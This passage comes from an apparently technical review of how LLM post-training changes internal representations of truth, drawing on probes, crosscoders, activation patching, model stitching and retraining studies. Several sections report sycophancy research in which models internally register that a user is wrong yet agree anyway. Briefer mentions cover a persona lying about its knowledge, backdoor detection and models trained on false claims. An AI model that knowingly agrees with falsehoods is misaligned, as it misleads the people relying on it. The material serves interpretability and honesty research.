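If β is 0.1 and rejecting the myth earns 0.3 more reward than endorsing it, the last term is −3 and the new L is −2. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same result holds whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from a program that checks answers, though many practical algorithms only approximate this objective.

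The objective therefore determines how far the log-odds should move on the training prompts, and all five changes move them equally far. The changes differ in plain text, in the neighbour's lines and on claims absent from training, and the objective sets no target for any of these.

Marks and colleagues give an example in which we can't even tell from a model's answers whether a character is lying. Suppose that a base model can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up and give the same answers without any character lying.

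Which change occurs depends on which one training can reach most easily from the base model's weights. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing mechanisms rather than build new ones, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for several purposes. That would make reweighting and persona shifts more likely than a new filter, but a general tendency isn't enough to tell us which change occurred in a particular case.

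### Two ways for a dichotomy to be false

The claim that post-training either changed the encoding or added a wrapper is a false dichotomy, because some cases fit neither description and some fit both.

Reweighting, persona shifts and readout switches fit neither the rewiring account nor the output-wrapper account. All three can leave t at −1, so they are not the change that the rewiring account describes. They also don't add a small transformation to an otherwise unchanged computation, as the output-wrapper account says.

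Post-training can also change both what the model believes and what it says in chat. Suppose t falls from −1 to −2.5 and a wrapper subtracts a further 1.5 in chat format. Then L = −2.5 + 2 − 1.5 = −2, and the model again endorses the myth 12% of the time. In plain text, L is −0.5 and the rate is 38%, about halfway back to the old answer.

Each fault leads to a different mistake in reasoning. *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism* (Tomić, 2021) points out that a false dichotomy is a false statement, not an argument, and sorts the bad arguments that people build with "or". One of these is logically valid but starts from an incomplete list of options. Someone who argues "a probe shows that the encoding is unchanged, so post-training must have added a wrapper" makes this mistake, because the probe's result fits a reweighting equally well.

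Another fallacy, affirming a disjunct, is to read "or" as "one or the other, but not both". An example is arguing that because the old answer partly returns in plain text, there is a wrapper, and therefore the encoding cannot have changed. In the mixed case above, there is a wrapper and the encoding has also changed.

Adding the missing options fixes an incomplete dichotomy. When options overlap, adding more doesn't help, and researchers have to measure how much each change contributed.

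### One change under several descriptions

The five changes also overlap. The neighbour and the doctor could both draw on the same t and c and differ only in how they weigh them. With weights of 1 and 3.2, the neighbour's L is 2.2. With weights of 2.7 and 0.5, the doctor's L is −2.2, which gives the 10% assumed earlier. The persona shift then replaces one pair of weights with the other in most answers. This change is both a reweighting and a new character, though a researcher who measured only the weights would report the first and one who read the model's prose would report the second.

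Bigelow and colleagues steer a network by editing its activations, which raises the log-odds of a persona by a constant amount. They interpret this as a higher prior probability for that persona. The intervention is therefore an edit to the activations, an offset to the log-odds and a persona shift, all at once. They refer to David Marr's levels of analysis, which describe a system by its behaviour, the algorithm behind the behaviour, or the mechanism that carries out the algorithm. "Persona shift" describes the behaviour, while "reweighting" is closer to the algorithm.

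A reweighting is a persona shift only if the new weights apply to the doctor alone. In that case, the neighbour still endorses the myth 90% of the time. If the new weights apply to every character, the neighbour's rate falls to 31%.

A readout switch can be the extreme case of a reweighting. Write the model with three inputs:

L = a·t + b·c + d·s

The weights are 1, 2 and 0 in the base model and 0, 0 and 1 after a complete switch. Halfway between, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, L is −0.5, and the model endorses the myth 38% of the time. There is no point along the way where reweighting ends and switching begins.

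This assumes that s was already in the base model. If post-training created s, the network has a new representation of the knuckle claim alongside the old one. Du and colleagues interpreted their patching results this way. Supporters of the rewiring account could then cite the new representation, and supporters of the output-wrapper account could cite the old one, which is still intact.

Whether a change counts as a change of encoding or of readout depends on which layer's state a researcher takes to be the encoding. Suppose the network computes t from two earlier features, medical evidence with the value −2 and folk testimony with the value +1. If it gives both a weight of 1, t is −1. If post-training raises the weight on medical evidence to 2.5, t becomes −5 + 1 = −4. This is the encoding change from the start of this section, but it is also a reweighting one step earlier in the network.

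It can also be hard to know whether a probe measures t. In two base models, Laubrock took a probe fitted to simple statements about cities and countries and applied it to negated versions of the same statements. The probe tended to rank the false negations above the true ones. It seems to have tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". A probe like this measures something between t and c, so a change in its reading may come from a change in either.

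### Calling everything else a wrapper

A defender of the dichotomy can repair it by defining "wrapper" as any change that leaves the encoding alone. The two options then cover all cases, because every change either alters the encoding or doesn't, and reweighting, persona shifts and readout switches become kinds of wrapper. Grouping these changes makes sense for someone who wants to know only whether the network still represents the knuckle claim as it did before.

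The broader definition makes the word much less informative. Jain and colleagues introduced the word to describe something more specific. They could often trace the added transformation to particular components in the latter half of the model. Pruning a few weights or neurons could remove it, and a few steps of further training could restore the old capability. The broader definition also includes the amplification of another capability, which they had treated as a separate possibility.

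A wrapper in the broad sense need not be small, late or fragile. Reweighting can change the answer to every claim on which truth and popularity disagree, and Laubrock's authorship results are a reminder that the responsible weights can be in early layers. Fragility also varies. The reweighted toy model and the model with the subtracted constant both have wrappers in this sense, but without the chat format, one endorses the myth 12% of the time and the other 73%.

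People may show that a change is a wrapper in the broad sense, then draw conclusions that follow only if it is a wrapper in the narrow sense. For example, they might use a probe to show that t has not moved, call the change a wrapper, and conclude that a little retraining will bring the myth back. The conclusion may be true, but the probe result gives almost no support for it.

Conversely, supporters of the rewiring account could count any change in the network's weights as rewiring. But all post-training changes weights, so their account would then be true of every assistant and would predict nothing about any of them.

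At the level of outputs, the training objective's best solution is the old log-odds plus a constant for each prompt, which is −3 in the toy model. This has exactly the form of a wrapper around the base model, and it describes all five internal changes equally well, including the encoding change. A definition of "wrapper" therefore has to refer to something inside the network, or every change will satisfy it.

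The broad definition does refer to something inside the model, but it still needs a rule for how much an encoding can change before it stops counting as spared. In Laubrock's experiments on negated statements, patching the states at the statement transferred most of the correction in OLMo 2, but at most 45%, 23% and 19% in three other models. A yes-or-no question about the encoding would either have the same answer for all four models or divide them at an arbitrary point.

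## Evidence from comparing models before and after post-training

Different internal changes can produce the same new answer, so researchers also directly compare a model's internals before and after post-training. They have examined how much information it takes to describe the difference between the base model and the assistant, whether both store facts in the same places and along the same directions, and which features only one of them has. Almost none of this work uses popular myths, so it is only indirect evidence about claims like the one about knuckles.

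### The size of the change

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the arguments from data, parameters and prompts for calling post-training superficial on one scale, which they call task complexity. A task, in their definition, consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

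C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program P with score(P) ≥ δ

The program can then use a model with weights θ, which don't count towards its length, and the result is written C(T, δ | θ). A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to process English as well as do the sums. With a good model available, a short prompt may be enough. When C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small, the model already contains most of the information that the task requires. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that pretrained models greatly shorten the program needed for many complex tasks of practical interest.

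No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs, which give an upper bound on that length. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and train the model on them when run, and others contain a small set of extra weights. They tested these programs on SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and on the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. The tasks were school maths problems, English-to-French translation, and following precise instructions.

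On their own, the pretrained models solved between 3% and 30% of the maths problems. A program of about 545 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

Post-training shortens the programs further. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best maths score, 58%, only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. The post-trained version reached 83%, and lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. They point out that part of the contrast may arise because the developers included training data for both the maths and the instruction tests in post-training.

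A short program can make a deep change, because its length doesn't determine where in the network it acts. For OLMo 3 on the maths problems, the best programs of medium length were the ones that contain training examples. Such a program takes up little space, but running it retrains the network, which can alter weights in every layer. Similarly, the rule "trust medical writing over folk belief" fits in a sentence, but if training built it into the layers that encode health claims, it could change the encoding of hundreds of myths, as in the rewiring account. A list of corrected answers to a million questions, by contrast, would be a very long program but purely an output wrapper.

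The length of a program limits how much new knowledge it can supply. Nobody could teach a network English and arithmetic in 545 bytes, so pretraining must have provided nearly all of both. Similarly, if a short program could make a base model reject most popular myths, the model must already have had some way to distinguish them from facts. None of the tasks in this study tests whether a short program can do this.

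In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 to 91% on the same maths benchmark by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. They used reinforcement learning; supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The size of an update therefore depends partly on the training method, which makes it an even poorer guide to what changed inside the model.

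### Where the two versions store facts

Du and colleagues looked inside the network instead. For both Llama 3.1 and Mistral, they compared the base model with the developer's finished assistant and with a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. They used simple, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, and some of the statements contained "not".

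For each model, they mapped where a fact affects the answer. They patched states from true statements into matching false ones, as in the example about Paris and Seattle, and recorded the log-odds of answering "TRUE" for every layer and token position. In every model, the patches that mattered were at the subject of the sentence, its object and the last position.

The maps of the base models and the finished assistants were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on every set of statements. For the versions with only supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were at least 0.97, except for one of −0.08. Du and colleagues attribute this exception to that model's poor performance on negated Spanish translations, where it gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements. Because post-training might never have affected such general facts, they repeated the test with facts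 from the fine-tuning data, and the correlations were just as high.

These figures slightly overstate how similar the maps are, because Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them, which removes small differences. Even after this step, individual points on two maps sometimes differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. More importantly, a map shows where a fact is stored, and two models could store different verdicts on the same claim in the same place. The result rules out a wholesale move of factual knowledge to new parts of the network, but neither account predicted one.

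### Patching between the two versions

A stricter test exchanges states between models. In forward patching, Du and colleagues stored the base model's state for a true statement and inserted it into the post-trained model while that model processed the false one. If the answer moved towards "TRUE", the post-trained model's later layers could still use the base model's encoding. Backward patching inserts the post-trained model's state into the base model.

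In the experiment, forward patching almost always worked, but backward patching often failed. If post-training had replaced the old encoding with a different one, forward patching should have failed, because the later layers would no longer be adapted to the old states. If it had left the encoding alone and added a small wrapper, the two models' states should have been interchangeable, and patching should have worked in both directions.

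Software often shows the same asymmetry. A new version of a word processor can open files from the old version, but the old version can't always open new files. If post-training likewise adds new representations to the old ones, as Du and colleagues conclude, then it changes more than the model's output but doesn't replace what was already there, so neither the simple output-wrapper account nor the simple rewiring account fits.

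The failures are unlikely to mean that base models ignore patches in general, because patches from their own runs worked well. But the result is less precise than the correlations, since Du and colleagues present it as heat maps and give no overall success rate. Backward patching can also succeed, as when Laubrock moved the correction to negated statements from a fine-tuned OLMo 2 into its base model. And a state that fails in the base model may differ from the base model's own state in format but not in what it implies about the fact.

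### Truth directions and refusal directions

Du and colleagues also compared the models' truth directions and found them very similar. A probe fitted to the Llama base model classified between 81% and 99% of the finished assistant's states correctly, depending on the subject, and was always within four percentage points of a probe fitted to the assistant itself. The two models' directions also had nearly the same effect when used for steering. On a scale where 1 means a complete reversal of the answer, the assistant's own direction scored 0.88 on statements about cities, and the base model's scored 0.90.

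The direction for refusing harmful requests gave a different result. Llama's assistant refused 98% of harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed its own refusal direction from its internal states, the rate fell to 1%, but when they removed the base model's refusal direction, it fell only to 95%. This contrast makes the result about truth more convincing, because it shows that the method can detect a direction that post-training has changed. The evidence would be stronger if the base model had refused more than 21% of the harmful requests, since its low refusal rate may have made its refusal direction harder to find.

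Two models can share a truth direction v even if one represents a particular claim as true and the other represents it as false. Suppose a researcher calculates v from 500 true statements and 500 false ones. Moving one statement to the other side changes the average of its group by only 1/500 of the distance moved. Post-training could therefore move the knuckle claim from the "true" side to the "false" side and leave v almost unchanged.

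The probes that Du and colleagues transferred show which side of the true/false boundary each statement falls on, and most statements stayed on the correct side. But these were uncontroversial statements, which a base model usually classifies correctly and which post-training would not be expected to move. To find out what happened to the knuckle claim, researchers would have to apply the base model's probe to it in both models, and do the same for many other misconceptions.

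There is also evidence that post-training changes how a model represents some kinds of truth relative to others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic or within a work of fiction, then tested whether these probes could detect sycophantic lies. To collect the lies, they asked a model a science question, asked it again with a biography of a user who claims expertise and prefers a certain answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer.

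They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen lie. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes fitted to ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the score fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen models and suggest that it may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

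This is compatible with Du and colleagues' findings, because the truth direction for plain facts can stay in place while the representation of lies told to please a user moves away from it. But it means that "post-training preserves the truth direction" is too broad a summary. Ying and colleagues argue that a model has many truth directions, some that work for every subject and some for only one. A comparison that uses a single kind of statement can miss a change in how these directions relate to each other.

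### Features that only the assistant has

Probes can only find what a researcher has decided to look for. Model diffing systematically compares a model's internal features before and after further training, to find differences nobody has specified in advance. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the main tools for this, the crosscoder. A crosscoder is a separate, smaller network that describes the states of two models with one shared list of features.

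To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and record their internal states at the same layer and position. An encoder converts each pair of states into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero for any given piece of text. Every feature also has two directions, one for each model. A decoder uses them to rebuild the two states:

base state ≈ f₁·d₁(base) + f₂·d₂(base) + …

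chat state ≈ f₁·d₁(chat) + f₂·d₂(chat) + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions so that both sums come close to the real states while few features are active at once. This second requirement, called sparsity, makes many features each respond to a single recognisable theme, such as requests for a summary. Researchers then compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If the lengths are about equal, the feature is useful for describing both models. If the base direction has shrunk to zero, the feature seems to belong to the chat model alone, which might suggest that post-training created it.

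Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that features that look new after post-training are often present in the base model too. The original crosscoder training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for each feature. The penalty is the feature's activation strength multiplied by the summed lengths of its two directions, one for each model. They identified two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look new.

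One is that the penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If the error and the penalty are weighted equally, removing the base direction lowers the penalty by 0.1 and raises the squared error by only about 0.01. So training tends to remove that direction, even though the feature is present in the base model.

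The other is that a shared feature can split in two. A feature with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. If the crosscoder instead uses one feature for the chat model and another for the base model, the penalty is still 1 + 1 = 2. Because the loss is the same, a concept that both models have can appear as a "chat-only" feature and a "base-only" feature.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how well each supposedly new feature could help reconstruct the base model's states. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, a small model from Google, at a middle layer. The original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features and has no penalty on length. Splitting a feature now takes up two of those places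 instead of one, which discourages splitting. Most of the chat-only features this version found were genuine.

One of the genuine features activates when a user says something false. Others respond to questions about the model's own experiences, to jokes, or to various kinds of requests the model should refuse. The false-information feature fits neither simple account well. It responds to false statements in general, so it is not a new judgment about any one claim, and it appears in the middle of the network, well before the output. It may rely on the base model's existing ability to distinguish true from false, and pass the result to the layers that prepare a correction. In that case, the model might judge the knuckle claim as it did before post-training, but that judgment would affect its reply in a new way.

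About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly at the markers the chat format puts around messages. Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's states and measured how much the predictions differed from the chat model's usual ones. Restoring the chat model's own states at the markers alone reduced that difference at least as much as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of what post-training adds therefore seems to depend on the chat format, as in the versions of the toy model that give the old answer again in plain text.

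The crosscoder leaves out part of the difference between the two models. When Minder and colleagues used all its features to turn base states into approximate chat states, the gap in predictions closed by 78% near the beginning of a reply but by only 59% over whole replies. They also noticed that the Gemma chat model's states were generally larger than the base model's. If the same is true of Llama and Mistral, which Du and colleagues studied, the difference in scale might explain some of the failed backward patches.

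### New features or old ones with more influence

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an old one that has begun to activate on different text. This limitation is serious here because reweighting old features is one of the main alternatives to both accounts.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how much each attention head in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 affected the answer when the prompt stated a wrong answer as fact. The heads that retrieve the correct answer had almost the same effects in both versions. The heads that carry the answer stated in the prompt were also present in both, but post-training amplified them. The ten strongest had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the post-trained one.

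In the toy model, this would be a reweighting that leaves t unchanged and gives more weight to what the user says. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that the final round of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints on the answer in two sets of public models. A reweighting can therefore make a model more or less truthful. If a pianist insists that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, an assistant could be more likely than its base model to agree with her, even if it retrieves the right answer just as well.

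Several newer diffing methods try to find differences that a standard crosscoder overlooks. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain that standard crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the error twice. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the features standard crosscoders do find to be exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret, because they tend to respond to many unrelated things. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model from the start. In a simulation where they knew which concepts were exclusive, their method found more of those concepts but also raised more false alarms.

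Another approach is to describe the difference between the two states instead of the states themselves. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a network that receives only this difference, the fine-tuned state minus the base state, and breaks it down into features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the crosscoder but add a term to its loss for how well it predicts the difference. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, take features learned from the model before fine-tuning and train them further on the fine-tuned model, which shows how fine-tuning changes them.

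Kassem and colleagues tested their method on ten models with narrow extra training, including some trained on invented documents to learn false claims. They could change the models' behaviour by steering along features the method found, including persona features. In a model trained on false claims about abortion, the strongest feature responded to words such as "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". This feature indicates the topic of the training, but a model simply trained on a lot of text about abortion votes might have the same feature without accepting the false claims.

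Narrow training may also be a poor guide to ordinary post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models and averaged the change in their internal states over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. This average alone often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, it pointed to the word "Culinary". The effect mostly disappeared when the training data also included ordinary text, so it looks like a kind of overfitting. The paper warns that methods that work on such models may not work on chat models, whose training covers far more subjects.

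### What a truth probe can miss

Much of the evidence about truth directions depends on probes, but a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode. Laubrock found that probes identified the truth of negated statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model he tested, including the base models that answered poorly on the same statements. If he had looked only at the probes, he would have concluded that post-training made no difference.

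Ying and colleagues found that even a direction that seems to represent truth in general can separate true from false without helping the model answer correctly. Its accuracy was between 85% and 100% in every area they tested. But when they steered a Llama model along it on about a thousand factual questions, the model's preference for correct answers became slightly weaker. Steering along most of the subject-specific directions slightly strengthened that preference. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a by-product of several specific ones that the model actually uses. Even steering along the specific directions mostly increased the model's confidence in answers it already had right and rarely corrected a wrong answer.

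A probe may also track something that usually accompanies truth, such as likelihood or coherence. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also a more likely sentence than "Seattle is in France" and fits better with what other text says about the city. A probe fitted to such pairs could detect likelihood or coherence instead of truth and still score very well. The difference would show up on popular myths such as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", which is false but which people often write. If a probe of the base model classifies this sentence as true, the model may represent it as true or only as familiar. If the probe's score for the sentence falls after post-training, the claim may just have become less likely in the kind of text that an assistant writes.

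Ying and colleagues tested whether probes detect what a user expects to hear. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements were expected, and they counted true statements as lies. A probe for literal truth should get these cases backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and a probe for expected statements should score near 1. Probes fitted to other kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they don't seem to measure either cleanly.

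The results also depend on which layer researchers examine and how they prompt the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions differ considerably between layers and emerge earlier in the network for factual statements than for reasoning problems. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions and how well they carried over to other statements. If post-training changes the layer at which a model computes whether a statement is true, researchers who compare only one fixed layer could mistake that shift for a change in which statements the model treats as true.

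*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared models that had learned a behaviour through rewards with models that had only received instructions. Patching in a single state reversed the reward-trained models' answers in at least 99% of trials, but the instructed models' answers in only about 51% to 61%. The instructed models had also behaved less reliably, and the difference disappeared in a comparison with matched models, so it is not good evidence that the way a model acquires a behaviour affects how it represents the truth. Base models and assistants can also differ in how reliably they answer true-or-false questions, so comparisons between them need the same kind of control.

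## Evidence from retraining models and swapping their parts

Comparing two models shows how they differ, but a difference inside the network may not affect the answer. Researchers can test for an effect by retraining a model, disabling some of its parts, or exchanging parts between two versions of it. Retraining acts on the whole network, so it reveals little about where a change is. Exchanging parts can narrow the change down to a layer and a stretch of the prompt.

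### Bringing back a lost ability

In 2023, Jain and colleagues proposed that further training adds a wrapper. Because it was unclear which abilities a full-sized language model already had, they worked with small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a network's weights. They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, each preceded by markers that specified a task, such as counting the letter *a*. Then they trained the networks on a new task, such as counting *b*.

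Networks that had rarely counted *b* before tended to count *a* and add one when the new data allowed this shortcut. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the old skill. Deleting 5 to 15 of them restored the ability to count *a* and damaged the ability to count *b*. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the internal states. These results were clearest at a low learning rate, when each training step changes the weights only slightly. At a higher rate, the probe sometimes did worse, so the same kind of training could damage the original computation.

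They then retrained the networks on the original task. Networks that had often counted *b* during pretraining recovered the lost skill in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely counted *b* needed about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count *b* first and was new to counting *a* needed 4,500. Recovering the skill therefore took fewer steps than learning it for the first time, though only about a third fewer for networks that had rarely counted *b*.

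A test on models that write children's stories gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues trained models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models and a control whose pretraining data had no twists each included twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the share had risen to 56% for the model and 31% for the control.

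When brief retraining revives an ability, it shows that the ability survived, but a network can count letters or write plot twists without treating any claim as true. Similarly, a former astrologer could quickly go back to writing horoscopes without believing in them again. Suppose that a few steps of retraining made an assistant say again that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The network must have kept some link between knuckles and arthritis, but it also needs that link to debunk the myth, so the quick return wouldn't show that it had kept the belief.

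We also can't infer from the speed of revival which internal change post-training made. In the toy model, the old answer returns when the log-odds rise by 3. Retraining could achieve this by removing the wrapper, restoring the old weights, bringing back the neighbour or raising the evidence *t*. A quick return shows only that at least one of these changes took little retraining. Retraining also produces a new model, which may believe something the assistant did not.

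### Silencing the heads that respond to errors

Suppose a user tells a model that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and it agrees. The model may not have represented the claim as false, or it may have done so and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey used two kinds of prompt. In one, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false, without a user's opinion. For each kind, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their average output differed between right and wrong answers. The two rankings used different trivia questions, so they couldn't agree merely because of shared subject matter.

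Many of the heads that ranked highest for users' errors also ranked highest for plain false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%.

Pandey then set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma to zero. The model's rate of agreement with users' wrong answers rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on plain true-or-false questions hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently helped the model contradict users, but it could judge statements without them.

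This makes it unlikely that the heads are where the model computes what is true. They seem to pass on to the reply a judgment that other parts of the network can also make. In the toy model, silencing them would be like reducing the weight on *t* whenever a user has stated an opinion. The model's answers could become much less honest without any change in its belief.

The result varies between models, though. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong answer in the test, and silencing its shared heads reduced its agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Its accuracy on plain statements was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so this measure could not have shown a loss of knowledge. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in larger networks.

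Qwen3-8B also provides some of the best evidence that a model can register an error and still agree with it. The model endorsed every wrong answer, even though its heads responded differently to right and wrong answers.

### What further post-training does to these heads

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 models have the same base weights but different post-training. Pandey found that sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3. Of the top 72 heads for each kind of prompt, 57 were shared in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3, so most of the overlap remained.

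Llama 3.3 may even rely more on this signal than Llama 3.1 does to resist users' errors. Pandey computed the direction that separates users' wrong answers from their right ones and removed it from both models' internal states. Sycophancy rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3, or by about 0.4 and 2.5 in log-odds. One would expect this difference if post-training had reweighted an existing feature.

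Meta may have changed many things between the two releases, so Pandey also ran a controlled experiment, using DPO on 1,000 preference pairs to train Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to correct users who were wrong and agree with users who were right. Including both cases kept the models from learning to disagree every time. A control run used the same prompts but shuffled which reply was preferred, so the models received a similar amount of training with no consistent preference to learn.

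Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Pandey then checked whether a probe trained on users' errors could still detect plain false statements. In Mistral, the probe's AUROC was 0.844 before training, 0.836 after it and 0.843 after the control run. In Gemma, the figures were 0.674, 0.648 and 0.676. All the changes were within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance.

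The large change in behaviour and small change in the probe fit a change of readout better than a change of encoding. But the training adjusted only small matrices added to the attention mechanism and left the original weights fixed, while full post-training can alter far more of the network. The Gemma probe was also weak before this training, so its stability is less informative about what the model represents.

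### Crossing early and late layers

Silencing works within one model, while *model stitching* joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. The hybrid's answers show which layers account for the differences between the two versions. A base model and its assistant version usually fit together without an adapter because they have the same architecture and the assistant was trained starting from the base model's weights.

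Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used such hybrids to ask whether a change in the late layers works on its own. For each prompt, Zhou found the first token on which the two models disagreed. Let Y be the log-odds of choosing the assistant's token over the base model's. One can measure how much Y rises when the assistant's late layers replace the base model's, first with the base model's early layers below them and then with the assistant's:

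C = (rise in Y on the assistant's early layers) − (rise in Y on the base model's early layers)

If post-training had added a self-contained wrapper near the output, C should be close to 0. Across five pairs of base models and assistants, the assistant's late layers raised Y by 0.76 when combined with the base model's early layers and by 2.44 when combined with the assistant's own, so C was 1.68. Most of the late layers' effect therefore depended on changes in the early layers. The prompts covered conversation, formatting and safety, so the result is about assistant behaviour in general and not about facts.

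A version of Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics gave a different result. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raised Y by 3.43 when combined with the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when combined with its own. The effect of a large change in the late layers can therefore depend very little on changes to the early layers, but only an experiment can show whether this is true in a particular case.

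Zhou also used two methods to train models to give the same answers in four formats. Some models received ordinary instructions, such as a request for plain text, while others had to learn an invented code for each format. Both groups used the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but the late layers depended more on the early ones after training with codes, with C higher by 5.56 in Qwen3 and by 4.18 in Llama 3.1. So in real networks too, the same answers can come from different internal changes.

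Late layers still matter. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models settle on their next token later in the network than base models do. Of the parts tested, the late layers' feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, influenced this delay most. Both findings can hold if late layers complete a change that earlier layers prepare.

### Exchanging stored states

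Stitching separates layers but treats all positions in the prompt alike. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) separated positions instead. When a model writes an answer, it uses information from the prompt through stored numbers called keys and values, which it computes for every earlier position. Loos and Eberle trained three assistants on twelve narrow tasks and swapped these numbers between each trained version and the original.

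Habits such as always replying in German largely moved with the stored numbers. The original model showed the habit when given the trained model's numbers, and the trained model mostly lost it when given the original's. Sycophancy about geography also transferred, though this often required swapping the numbers for the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's. Skills such as converting Georgian spelling into pronunciation mostly stayed with the trained weights.

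Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the chat-format markers and the last token of the prompt. Loos and Eberle suggest that training can write a kind of steering signal into these positions, which activates behaviour the original model could already produce. In the toy model, this would allow a readout switch or a persona shift with no change at the words about knuckles. Exchanging the numbers had less effect when training used higher learning rates or updated all the weights, so the pattern may be weaker in ordinary post-training.

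### Two judgments that moved in opposite directions

Laubrock combined stitching with patching by position and applied both to questions with known answers. One main question was whether a human or an AI had written a German text. He used students' unpublished chat messages, local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. The evidence for the answer is in the text itself, so a wrong answer can't be due to the model not remembering a fact. The other main question was whether negated statements about cities were true.

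To compare the probes with the models' own answers, he used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. A negative d′ means that the model rates human texts as more AI-like than actual AI texts. A general leaning towards "human" can't make d′ negative.

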